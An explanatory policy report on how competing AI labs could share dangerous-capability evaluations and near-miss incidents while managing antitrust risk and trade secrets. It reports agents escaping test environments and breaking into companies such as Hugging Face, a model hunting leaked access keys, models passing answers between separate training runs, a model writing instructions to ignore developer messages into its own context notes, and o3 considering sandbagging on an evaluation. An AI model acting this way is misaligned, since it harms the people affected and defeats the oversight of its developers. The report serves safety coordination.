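# How Rival AI Labs Can Share Dangerous Capability Findings Without Sharing Competitive Secrets

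## What dangerous findings do AI labs hold, and why are they hard to share?

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or attack computer systems, and sometimes they find one. At other times the test itself goes wrong and the model does something nobody authorised. In both cases the lab learns something that could help its rivals, which build similar systems by similar methods and may soon face the same problem.

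In the summer of 2026, two rival labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the same problem. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own, escaped supposedly secure environments at both labs and hacked into companies. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from the same two labs also attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

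A full account of such an event might help the other labs a great deal, but it might also reveal trade secrets to them and provide evidence for lawsuits. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists exchanging information about incidents and near misses among the useful things labs could do together, and argues that even the possibility of antitrust action may deter them.

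Five kinds of arrangement might let labs warn each other without revealing competitive secrets. A clean team is a small, named group that may see a rival's sensitive information but may pass on only approved conclusions. A trusted third party collects findings and decides, under agreed rules, what to tell the other labs. Coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. Incident-sharing bodies, such as those in aviation and cybersecurity, pool reports from a whole industry. Cryptographic methods let labs compare or prove certain facts without sharing their data. How well each arrangement can work depends on what a finding consists of and which parts a rival needs.

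### Inside an evaluation result

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large labs' industry body, describes evaluations as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain, followed by analysis. Some evaluations are sets of questions, and others are experiments with human participants.

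In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stood in for the dangerous work. About half had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models of the day, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). On that measure the models gave no uplift, the field's word for how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

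Those two numbers, 5.2 and 6.6, are reassuring, but they would have misled a rival lab that received nothing else. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, which a lab with only the two numbers could not have done. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 participants as requesting the right materials, but only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Bad advice from the models explained part of the failure, and 2026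 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Test results also depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model). In Zhang's study, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were getting much less from the models than they could have. A lab with weak elicitation can declare a model safe when it isn't. But techniques that improve performance this much are also commercially valuable, which gives labs a reason not to share them.

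An evaluation result therefore comes in layers, and a rival could use each of them in two ways.

| Layer | Use for safety | Use in competition |
|---|---|---|
| The bare warning | Test its own models for the same ability, sooner and harder | Infer that the ability is within reach and that the sender has a strong model |
| The score | Judge how serious the danger is | Rank the sender's unreleased model against its own |
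| The test tasks | Run the same test and compare | Train on the tasks, to gain the skill or just to score well |
| The elicitation method | Find out whether its own tests were too weak | Make its products more capable |
| Facts about the model, such as its size, data and training | Judge whether its own model is similar enough to share the danger | Copy the recipe |
| The release date | Know how long it has to prepare safeguards | Time its own launch and set its prices |

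Sharing even the findings in the top row reveals competitive information, because a lab that warns rivals that its unreleased model is dangerously good at biology also tells them that the model is good at biology. Skill at laboratory work is a hazard, but labs also advertise it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks as a step towards helping scientists. The same is true of hacking. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum calls many cyber capabilities inherently dual-use and asks firms to weigh their benefits to defenders.

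Once a model has trained on a test, whether by design or by accident, its score on that test no longer means much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* therefore publishes scores for dozens of models but withholds the questions to keep them out of training data.

Labs could share the risks they find while withholding how they built the model. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose roughly this in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Under their scheme, only governments would see how a developer builds its models, while other developers would see risks, harms and safety measures, provided they contribute reports of their own. This split works well enough for the release date and most facts about the model, because a rival can act on the warning without them. It is harder to apply to elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's capabilities. Kolt and colleagues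 admit that their categories overlap. In their list for biology, methods for optimising a model's biological abilities go only to governments, but details of the fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software and tools around a model) that testers used also go to rival developers. Those can be the same methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a mutual interest, but warns that ways of eliciting more of them could be sensitive to share.

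Labs are careful with this material even when the recipient isn't a competitor, so rivals are unlikely to get better terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk, but only "where appropriate" and subject to proprietary concerns.

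### Inside a near-miss report

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because someone stopped it or by luck. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes near misses from hazards, situations and harm events. A hazard is a condition in the system, such as a gap in the barriers around a test environment. It becomes a situation when the system meets the outside world, for example when a lab runs an agent capable of finding the gap. If the agent gets through, the event is a near miss if it does no damage and a harm event if it does. By these definitions, OpenAI's best-known incident was a harm event, because in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached some private data.

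Less serious incidents are far more common. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, a model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys. In another, models used an internal software repository to pass answers between training runs that should have been separate. Later that month, *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. No lab could read that many reports from a rival, so someone has to choose which ones to share.

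The most useful part of a near-miss report is usually the description of what the model did, and this reveals little. If a lab reports that its models left notes in a shared software repository, for example, any lab with a similar repository can check whether its own models are doing the same. The route an agent took is almost as useful because rivals can close the same gap, but attackers might exploit it before it is fixed, which is a greater worry than what competitors might learn. An account of how staff noticed the behaviour, and how long it took them, helps other labs detect it too, but also shows customers and courts how good the sender's monitoring was.

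Explaining why an agent misbehaved can reveal commercial secrets, because the lab may have to say what it was training the agent to do and what it rewarded. Even a short notice reveals something. In one of its six disclosures, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model of its Astra family had written instructions to ignore developer messages into its own context summaries, the notes a model keeps when a task outgrows its working memory. Readers also learned from this that an unreleased Astra model worked from such notes. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report describe the hazardous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. Readers lose almost nothing by these omissions when the cause was a gap in the agent's containment, but the omissions may remove the lesson when the cause lies in the training.

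A near-miss report usually contains fewer trade secrets than an evaluation result, but it is more embarrassing to the lab. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had by then found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

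### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), a brief, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, terms that people often use interchangeably. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust, runs in several directions, and happens before an incident occurs. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets a set threshold, and is usually required by law. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it as it unfolds, done mostly by the affected lab's own staff.

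If an agent breaks out of a test, the lab responds by cutting the agent's connection, reports the escape by notifying a state agency, and shares the finding by telling a rival's security team which gap the agent used.

The Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share certain findings, thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than mandatory reports. It fears that broad reporting duties would make serious cases hard to find among the many reports, and that labs would tell one another less if sharing information triggered a legal obligation. The Forum represents the companies that would have these duties, so its preference deserves some skepticism. But Wei and Heim reach a related conclusion after examining nine safety-critical industries. They find that systems rarely try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the fear of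 a fine deters people who know what happened from reporting it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research institute GovAI, instead recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those in training and internal use, with a trial of legal protection for candid reporters.

A report to an authority does not by itself reach other labs. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry. Publication can fill some of the gap. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to disclosing cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions. The targets are six business days for simple cases, twelve for those that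 need a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was doing this voluntarily because there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards.

### Two test cases and six criteria

Two invented cases allow a like-for-like comparison of the five mechanisms.

In the evaluation case, a lab tests a model it has not released. On a harmless stand-in for hazardous laboratory work, 20% of novices succeed without the model and 45% succeed with it, which is 2.25 times the success rate. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', that would mean about 15 successes against 35, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The 2.25 figure is plausible. When Hong and colleagues pooled their data, they estimated a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that was with mid-2025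 models. The lab wants its rivals to check their own models before release, without learning how it got this performance from its model or when the model will go on sale.

In the near-miss case, a lab is testing an agent that gains network access it should not have. Staff stop it after 40 minutes, and no harm results. Rival labs need to know how the agent gained access and what sign revealed it. The lab would rather not discuss what it was training the agent to do, or why the alarm took 40 minutes.

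Six criteria apply to every mechanism in both cases:

- Speed. In the evaluation case the warning has to arrive before a rival releases a comparable model. In the near-miss case it has to arrive before another agent finds the same way out, which could be the next day, and OpenAI's six business days would be slow.
- Leakage of secrets, including whatever a rival can infer from a message that never states it.
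- Whether the receiver can act on the message. "Be careful with biology" is true and useless. The Forum's brief calls information that arrives without context or clear relevance noise.
- Whether the receiver can believe it. A rival may suspect the sender of exaggerating a danger to slow others down, or of playing one down. Honest mistakes happen too, as when 56 apparently correct requests for materials turned out to hide 27 wrong choices or methods.
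- Legal cover, meaning protection for sender and receiver against antitrust claims and against lawsuits that use the warning as evidence.
- Whether it works with only about six participants. The Forum has piloted its sharing among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When one of six sends an unsigned report, each receiver has five suspects at most. Kolt and colleagues note that the choice of evaluations can reveal who ran them, and if only one of the five is known to run trials on novices, there is nothing left to guess.

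## What do the labs already tell each other?

The largest American labs have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025, and that summer two of them tested each other's models. Little about the agreement or the tests is public, and most of what is public concerns attacks by outsiders, such as tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Very little of it covers what a lab's own unreleased models can do or have done.

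### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made the arrangement public on 28 March 2025. All six member firms had signed. Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data.
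- Threats, meaning attempts by someone to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A lab might share who the attackers are, how they get in or what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. During that time it also held trial briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports. Both companies were publishing this material anyway, so the briefings tested the channel without risking many secrets.

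Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models more safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a firm's own systems.

This restriction works well for a jailbreak, because a rival has little commercial use for one. It works less well in the evaluation case, where a lab's unreleased model more than doubles novices' success at laboratory work. The finding fits the third category, and a rival could properly use it to design its own tests. But the rival's managers would then know how strong the sender's next model was, and would find it hard to ignore this when choosing a launch date.

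Two progress reports describe the results. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts (requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose), including guidance on what models should answer and datasets for testing them. The May brief adds that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but does not describe any.

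The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, and its progress reports don't give the number of findings shared or describe any penalty for a member that withholds or misuses a finding. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the labs share. The Forum depends on the labs for funding, so its description of the first year as "promising" is weak evidence without figures.

Several important developers are outside the agreement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted in August 2026 that the Forum's members did not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any startup or smaller firm. The Forum had announced in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies.

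No Chinese lab is a member either, and this gap will probably be harder to close, because the Forum treats some Chinese labs as a threat to its members. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, but that the lead had shrunk to four to six months. On those figures, a Chinese lab could reach the ability in the evaluation case about half a year after the sender, without having received the warning. If it then released the model for anyone to download, the safeguards Forum members had prepared would not apply to it.

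### Sharing against model copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when an outside company does it at industrial scale and against the owner's terms of service, for example by using deceptive accounts to collect millions of answers. The copy gains much of the original's ability but doesn't reliably inherit its safeguards.

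On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. Just Security, drawing on work by a Washington think tank, lists data that could help: details of suspicious accounts, their traffic sources, patterns in their behaviour, and hashed prompts, which are converted into codes that other labs can match but not read.

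Data about copying may be the easiest kind for rivals to share, because they describe somebody else's conduct and reveal little about how a lab builds its models. The copying also costs all the labs money. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an estimate by US authorities that American labs lose billions of dollars in revenue a year.

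Even so, Meserole testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" (quoted in Just Security). His written statement, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), asked for clear guidance on what security information competitors may share under antitrust and export control law.

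Bloomberg's report and Meserole's testimony are compatible because detecting copying is different from countering it. Labs detect copying by comparing evidence, but to counter it they might have to act together, for instance by agreeing to limit who can use their newest models. That looks much more like an agreement among competitors to restrict supply. Just Security goes further, stating that US companies are not collaborating at all to stop the copying. Its authors helped develop a proposed antitrust exemption, so they have a reason to stress the antitrust obstacle, and Bloomberg's report suggests that they overstate it.

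The caution also affects individual researchers. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other companies directly. Employees of leading labs often say off the record that this is a central reason they don't collaborate more. In the near-miss case, an engineer who had to wait for legal review could easily warn the other labs too late.

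If lawyers hesitate over the conduct of a common adversary, they will probably hesitate more over a lab's own unreleased model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Labs have gone furthest in sharing findings about their own models in an exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in June and early July 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to the public.

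Each lab relaxed some safeguards that were external to its models, rather than trained into them, because these would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) calls this common practice in dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI ran all its tests of the Claude models through a public API, the interface that customers' software uses, so apart from the relaxed safeguards it had much the same access as a paying customer.

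The exercise focused much more on what a model is inclined to do (its propensities) than on what it is able to do (its capabilities). A model that agrees to help plan an attack has a dangerous propensity, but it may not be capable of producing a useful plan. OpenAI said it was looking for worrying behaviours a model might attempt, not estimating how likely they were in the real world.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

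| Area | What OpenAI did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Following the right instructions | Hid a password or phrase in the model's instructions and tried to talk the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 on the password test |
| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The reasoning models from both labs mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way more often |
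| Hallucination, or making up facts | Asked factual questions without letting the model look anything up | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
| Scheming, or pursuing a goal by deception | Ran 13 staged scenarios 100 times each | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

On the jailbreak tests, an automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader had often passed blunt refusals but failed answers that steered the user towards something harmless. A lab that received only the scores would have underestimated Claude's safeguards.

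The scheming tests produced something closer to a warning that other labs could use. In one scenario, o3 believed that a high test score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge, and it reasoned about deliberately getting questions wrong, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters to any lab that runs dangerous capability evaluations, because a model that hides its ability can pass as safe. OpenAI also found that when o3 planned to lie, it usually stated its intention plainly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4's reasoning was often harder to interpret. Anthropic could use this finding directly, since reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch misbehavior.

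Anthropic tested how models handle misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with abuse, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI responded that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It still valued the less familiar tests, such as those on whistleblowing, because they covered situations that its own tests had not.

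OpenAI gives no reason for testing only released models, but the choice avoided most of the competitive problems that evaluation results usually raise. A released model's launch date is no longer secret, and rivals can already measure its abilities by buying access. The public API also reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model.

It also delayed the results. By the time the two companies published them, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so the four OpenAI models Anthropic had tested were no longer its newest. In the evaluation case, the sender has to warn its rivals before releasing its own model, and neither lab did that in the 2025 exercise.

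Testing a rival's model has two other limits. Testers know their own models better than a competitor's, and OpenAI warned that this made exact comparisons unfair. This could be a serious problem for a capability test, because the testers' elicitation might be too weak to show what the rival's model can do. Testers also have to send their questions to the rival's servers, so the rival could in principle collect them and train on them.

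### A second round that failed

OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and suggested that shared tools and standards would make the next round easier. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies later came close to a further agreement. By September 2026, the deal had clearly failed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on other media coverage, reports that the two companies got as far as drafting contracts, then abandoned the plan for unknown reasons.

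Ehsan suggests several possible reasons. A tester learns where its rival's model breaks and could use the model's answers for distillation. If a lab released a model despite a competitor's written warning, the warning could also become evidence in court. Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said a lab's liability in that situation "would be enormous".

These explanations are speculative. The 2025 exercise went ahead despite the first two risks, so they probably can't explain the failure on their own unless the new deal was broader. The fear of liability may have grown since then, because agents from both labs had broken into other companies' systems by the time the new deal failed.

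Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working with both rivals on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Three months earlier, Meserole had described members as too wary of antitrust law to discuss countering distillation. The two statements may concern different subjects, since a lab can describe a safety problem to a rival without agreeing on any joint action. The article gives no example of a finding that the three companies had exchanged, so it is weak evidence that members had stopped being so wary.

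### Attacks from outside and findings from inside

Sorting the known exchanges by where the danger came from gives a rough picture of what the labs are willing to share.

| Exchange | What the labs shared | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum's trial briefings | Published jailbreaks and threat reports | Outsiders |
| Sharing under the Forum's agreement | Security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols | Mostly outsiders |
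| The Forum's work on dual-use prompts | Guidance on answers, and test datasets | Users seeking dangerous help, and models able to give it |
| Sharing on distillation | Information for detecting copying | Outsiders |
| The 2025 cross-evaluation | Test results for six released models | The models' own behaviour |
| OpenAI's 2026 work with Anthropic and Google | Not public | Not public |

Most of the published examples concern attacks from outside. The work on dual-use prompts comes closest to dangerous capabilities, and the cross-evaluation examined the models' own behavior. None is a warning about a specific dangerous capability in an unreleased model or a report of a near miss.

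Labs may have passed on such warnings in private. Capabilities of concern are one of the agreement's three categories, and because the channel is confidential, outsiders can hardly tell how often members use it to report them, if at all. But the Forum had good reason to publicize its successes, and it could have mentioned a capability warning without naming the lab or the model. The examples it gave were jailbreaks and security flaws, which probably make up most of what members share.

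The pattern also fits the labs' interests. A lab that has been attacked gains directly if it reports the attack and other labs then recognise the attacker. But when a lab reports a finding about its own model, it gives up some of its competitive advantage, and if the finding is a near miss, it also admits a failure.

The agreement's categories also don't mention near misses. The first category covers flaws in models, but in the near-miss case the flaw was in the barrier around the model. The second covers people trying to gain access to a model, rather than a model getting out. The closest match is model autonomy, one of the examples in the third category, but a report on what an agent can do might omit how it got out and what sign revealed that it had.

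The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses, and it stated in slides for a May 2026 government workshop that it plays no part in mandatory reporting. Its channel would suit near misses better with a fourth category for containment failures. This would be a small change to the agreement, which OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs whose agents escaped in the summer of 2026, have already signed.

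## What does competition law let rivals share?

In the United States, a lab can probably tell its rivals about a danger lawfully if it leaves out prices, launch dates and other commercial plans. Labs that agree with each other to hold back their models because of the danger may be breaking the law, even if their reasons are good. The public argument about AI and antitrust in 2026 was mostly about such agreements, but they are easy to confuse with sharing information about dangers, and a company lawyer who fears an unlawful agreement may forbid the sharing too.

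### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the main US rule on agreements between competitors. It prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so a lab that decides on its own to delay a model does not break the rule, even if its rivals delay theirs too.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning they condemn the agreement without considering any justification for it. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

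Safety is difficult to weigh against harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which rests on the assumption that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the labs, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

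The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases and can win three times their losses, known as treble damages. So even a sympathetic federal government could not guarantee that a lab wouldn't be sued.

### Passing on a warning and agreeing to slow down

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. When a model fails a dangerous capability evaluation, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Sharing news of the failure is an exchange of information, but pausing together looks like a restriction of output. Felstead analysed several versions of the scheme and other kinds of cooperation. The legal risk depends heavily on what the labs promise each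 other.

| What the labs do | How a US court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model without any agreement | No violation |
| A lab describes a danger to its rivals, and each decides alone what to do | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| The lab also reveals its launch date or planned prices | Rule of reason, with a much weaker defence |
| Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests might earn it the rule of reason |
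| The labs sign an agreement to pause | Considerable risk of per se illegality |
| A statute orders every lab to pause | No violation |

Companies can face antitrust claims for exchanging information even if they never agree on prices or output. In *Todd v. Exxon*, a federal appeals court revived a claim that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had exchanged details of what they paid certain employees. The information doesn't have to concern prices or pay. The Justice Department once challenged actuarial consulting firms for telling one another how they used contract terms that limited their liability to clients. In both cases, the information could help companies match their rivals' terms and compete less hard.

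If a lab reports a near miss by explaining how its agent gained network access and what sign revealed it, rivals learn how to secure their test environments but nothing about what to charge or when to launch. The evaluation case is harder because rivals could also infer from the warning that the lab has a strong unreleased product, and Felstead notes that such inferences could cause legal difficulty. Felstead still expects most safety collaboration to survive the rule of reason. On this view, the deterrent is the uncertainty and the cost of years in court.

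### The lost safe harbours

Companies used to have official guidance on which exchanges were safe. Danks, O'Toole and Stephen (2026), in *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage*, trace it to 1996, when the Justice Department and the FTC set out "safety zones" for healthcare providers that exchanged information on prices or wages. An exchange qualified if it met all of these conditions:

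- A third party managed it.
- At least five providers contributed data.
- No provider accounted for more than 25% of any statistic, by weight.
- The results concealed each provider's own figures.
- The data were more than three months old.

The agencies later extended the approach to other industries, then withdrew it in February 2023. Officials called it outdated, partly because algorithms had changed how much competitors could learn from different types of data.

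Frontier labs would have found the zone hard to use. Suppose six labs make up the whole market, with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4%. They pool a statistic weighted by market share, such as the proportion of users' requests that their safeguards block. They have enough contributors, but the largest lab supplies 35% of the data, which is over the 25% limit. If it leaves, the second lab supplies 38% of the data (25 out of the remaining 65) and the third supplies 31% (20 out of 65), so both are over the limit. If they leave too, only three contributors remain. The six could qualify if none of them had more than a quarter of the market, or if the statistic gave each lab equal weight, in which case each would supply about 17%.

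In both test cases, one lab supplies all the information in the warning, so it isn't a pooled statistic, and the information is a few days old. Waiting three months would use up at least half of the four-to-six-month lead that American models have over foreign ones, by Meserole's figures. An exchange outside the zone could still be legal, since a court could uphold it on the facts, but the companies had to go ahead without the zone's assurance.

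A second set of guidelines, from 2000, covered collaboration between competitors more generally. They presumed a collaboration lawful if the partners together held no more than 20% of the market, or, for joint research, if at least three independent research efforts remained that could serve as close substitutes. In the example above, the three smallest labs could have worked together under the 20% rule, but no pair that included one of the three largest would have qualified. The guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse collaborations that met neither test.

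The agencies withdrew these guidelines too, in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). In February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance, but they had not issued any by July, according to Danks and colleagues. Days after requesting comments, the Justice Department told a court that information exchanges need case-by-case analysis, so the replacement may be less specific than companies hope.

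Labs can reduce their legal risk in two other ways. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would probably respond to a plan, but Just Security notes that getting one often takes months. They can also register a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must then apply the rule of reason to the venture, and a plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not treble damages. The act covers exchanges of research information but excludes restrictions on output, so it might protect a shared warning but not a joint pause.

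An article in Just Security argues that the act probably wouldn't help much, because it requires a formal contract and AI research moves too fast for that. This seems too pessimistic for repeated exchanges between the same companies. Frontier Model Forum members have already signed one standing agreement, and labs could in principle register a standing research venture before anyone has an urgent finding to share.

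### Exchanges through a third party

A case against Agri Stats, a company that collects data from meat processors, has made it risky to assume that an information exchange is safe because a third party runs it. Some companies may have assumed this because the 1996 zones favoured such exchanges. The Justice Department and several states sued in 2023, alleging that the largest American chicken, pork and turkey processors used Agri Stats to exchange details of their prices, output and costs. Each processor supplied data weekly and received reports that ranked it against its competitors. The reports left out names, but according to the complaint, the figures were so detailed that processors routinely worked out whose they were.

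The government didn't have to allege a secret deal to fix prices. As Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) explains, its case treated the exchange itself as the violation. Agri Stats failed to get the case dismissed and settled on 7 May 2026, shortly before the trial. Under the settlement:

- Every statistic must draw on at least three contributors, none supplying more than 70% of the data.
- The data must generally be at least 45 days old, or 90 days for some figures on production decisions.
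- Agri Stats must stop its sales reports and remove details that could identify a company or plant.
- It must sell its remaining reports to any interested buyer in the United States, including those that contribute no data.
- A monitor will check that it complies.

The six labs in the example would easily meet the first condition, but a warning from a single lab would not. Failing the condition does not make the warning unlawful, because the settlement binds only Agri Stats and concerns commercial data. The settlement's more useful lessons for an AI intermediary are about how to run the exchange.

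Taking names off reports won't be enough if recipients can guess the sender, and with six labs they often could. The settlement also ended Agri Stats' "give-to-get" policy, which let only contributors see the reports and left the processors' customers without the same information. Kolt and colleagues' scheme for AI has a similar rule. The rule gives labs a reason to take part, and hazard reports are much less useful for raising prices, but a startup outside the exchange could complain, as a meat buyer could, that it was denied the information. Reports that describe how to get dangerous help from a model can't be opened to everyone, but an intermediary could admit any developer that can keep them secure, whether or not it has findings to offer.

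Danks and colleagues compare Agri Stats with RealPage, a software company that used landlords' private data to recommend rents. The government's theory against RealPage was closer to ordinary price-fixing, because competing landlords knowingly handed pricing decisions to the same system. An intermediary that told each lab how long to delay its model would be uncomfortably close to that arrangement. It is safer for the intermediary to describe the danger and let each lab decide how to respond.

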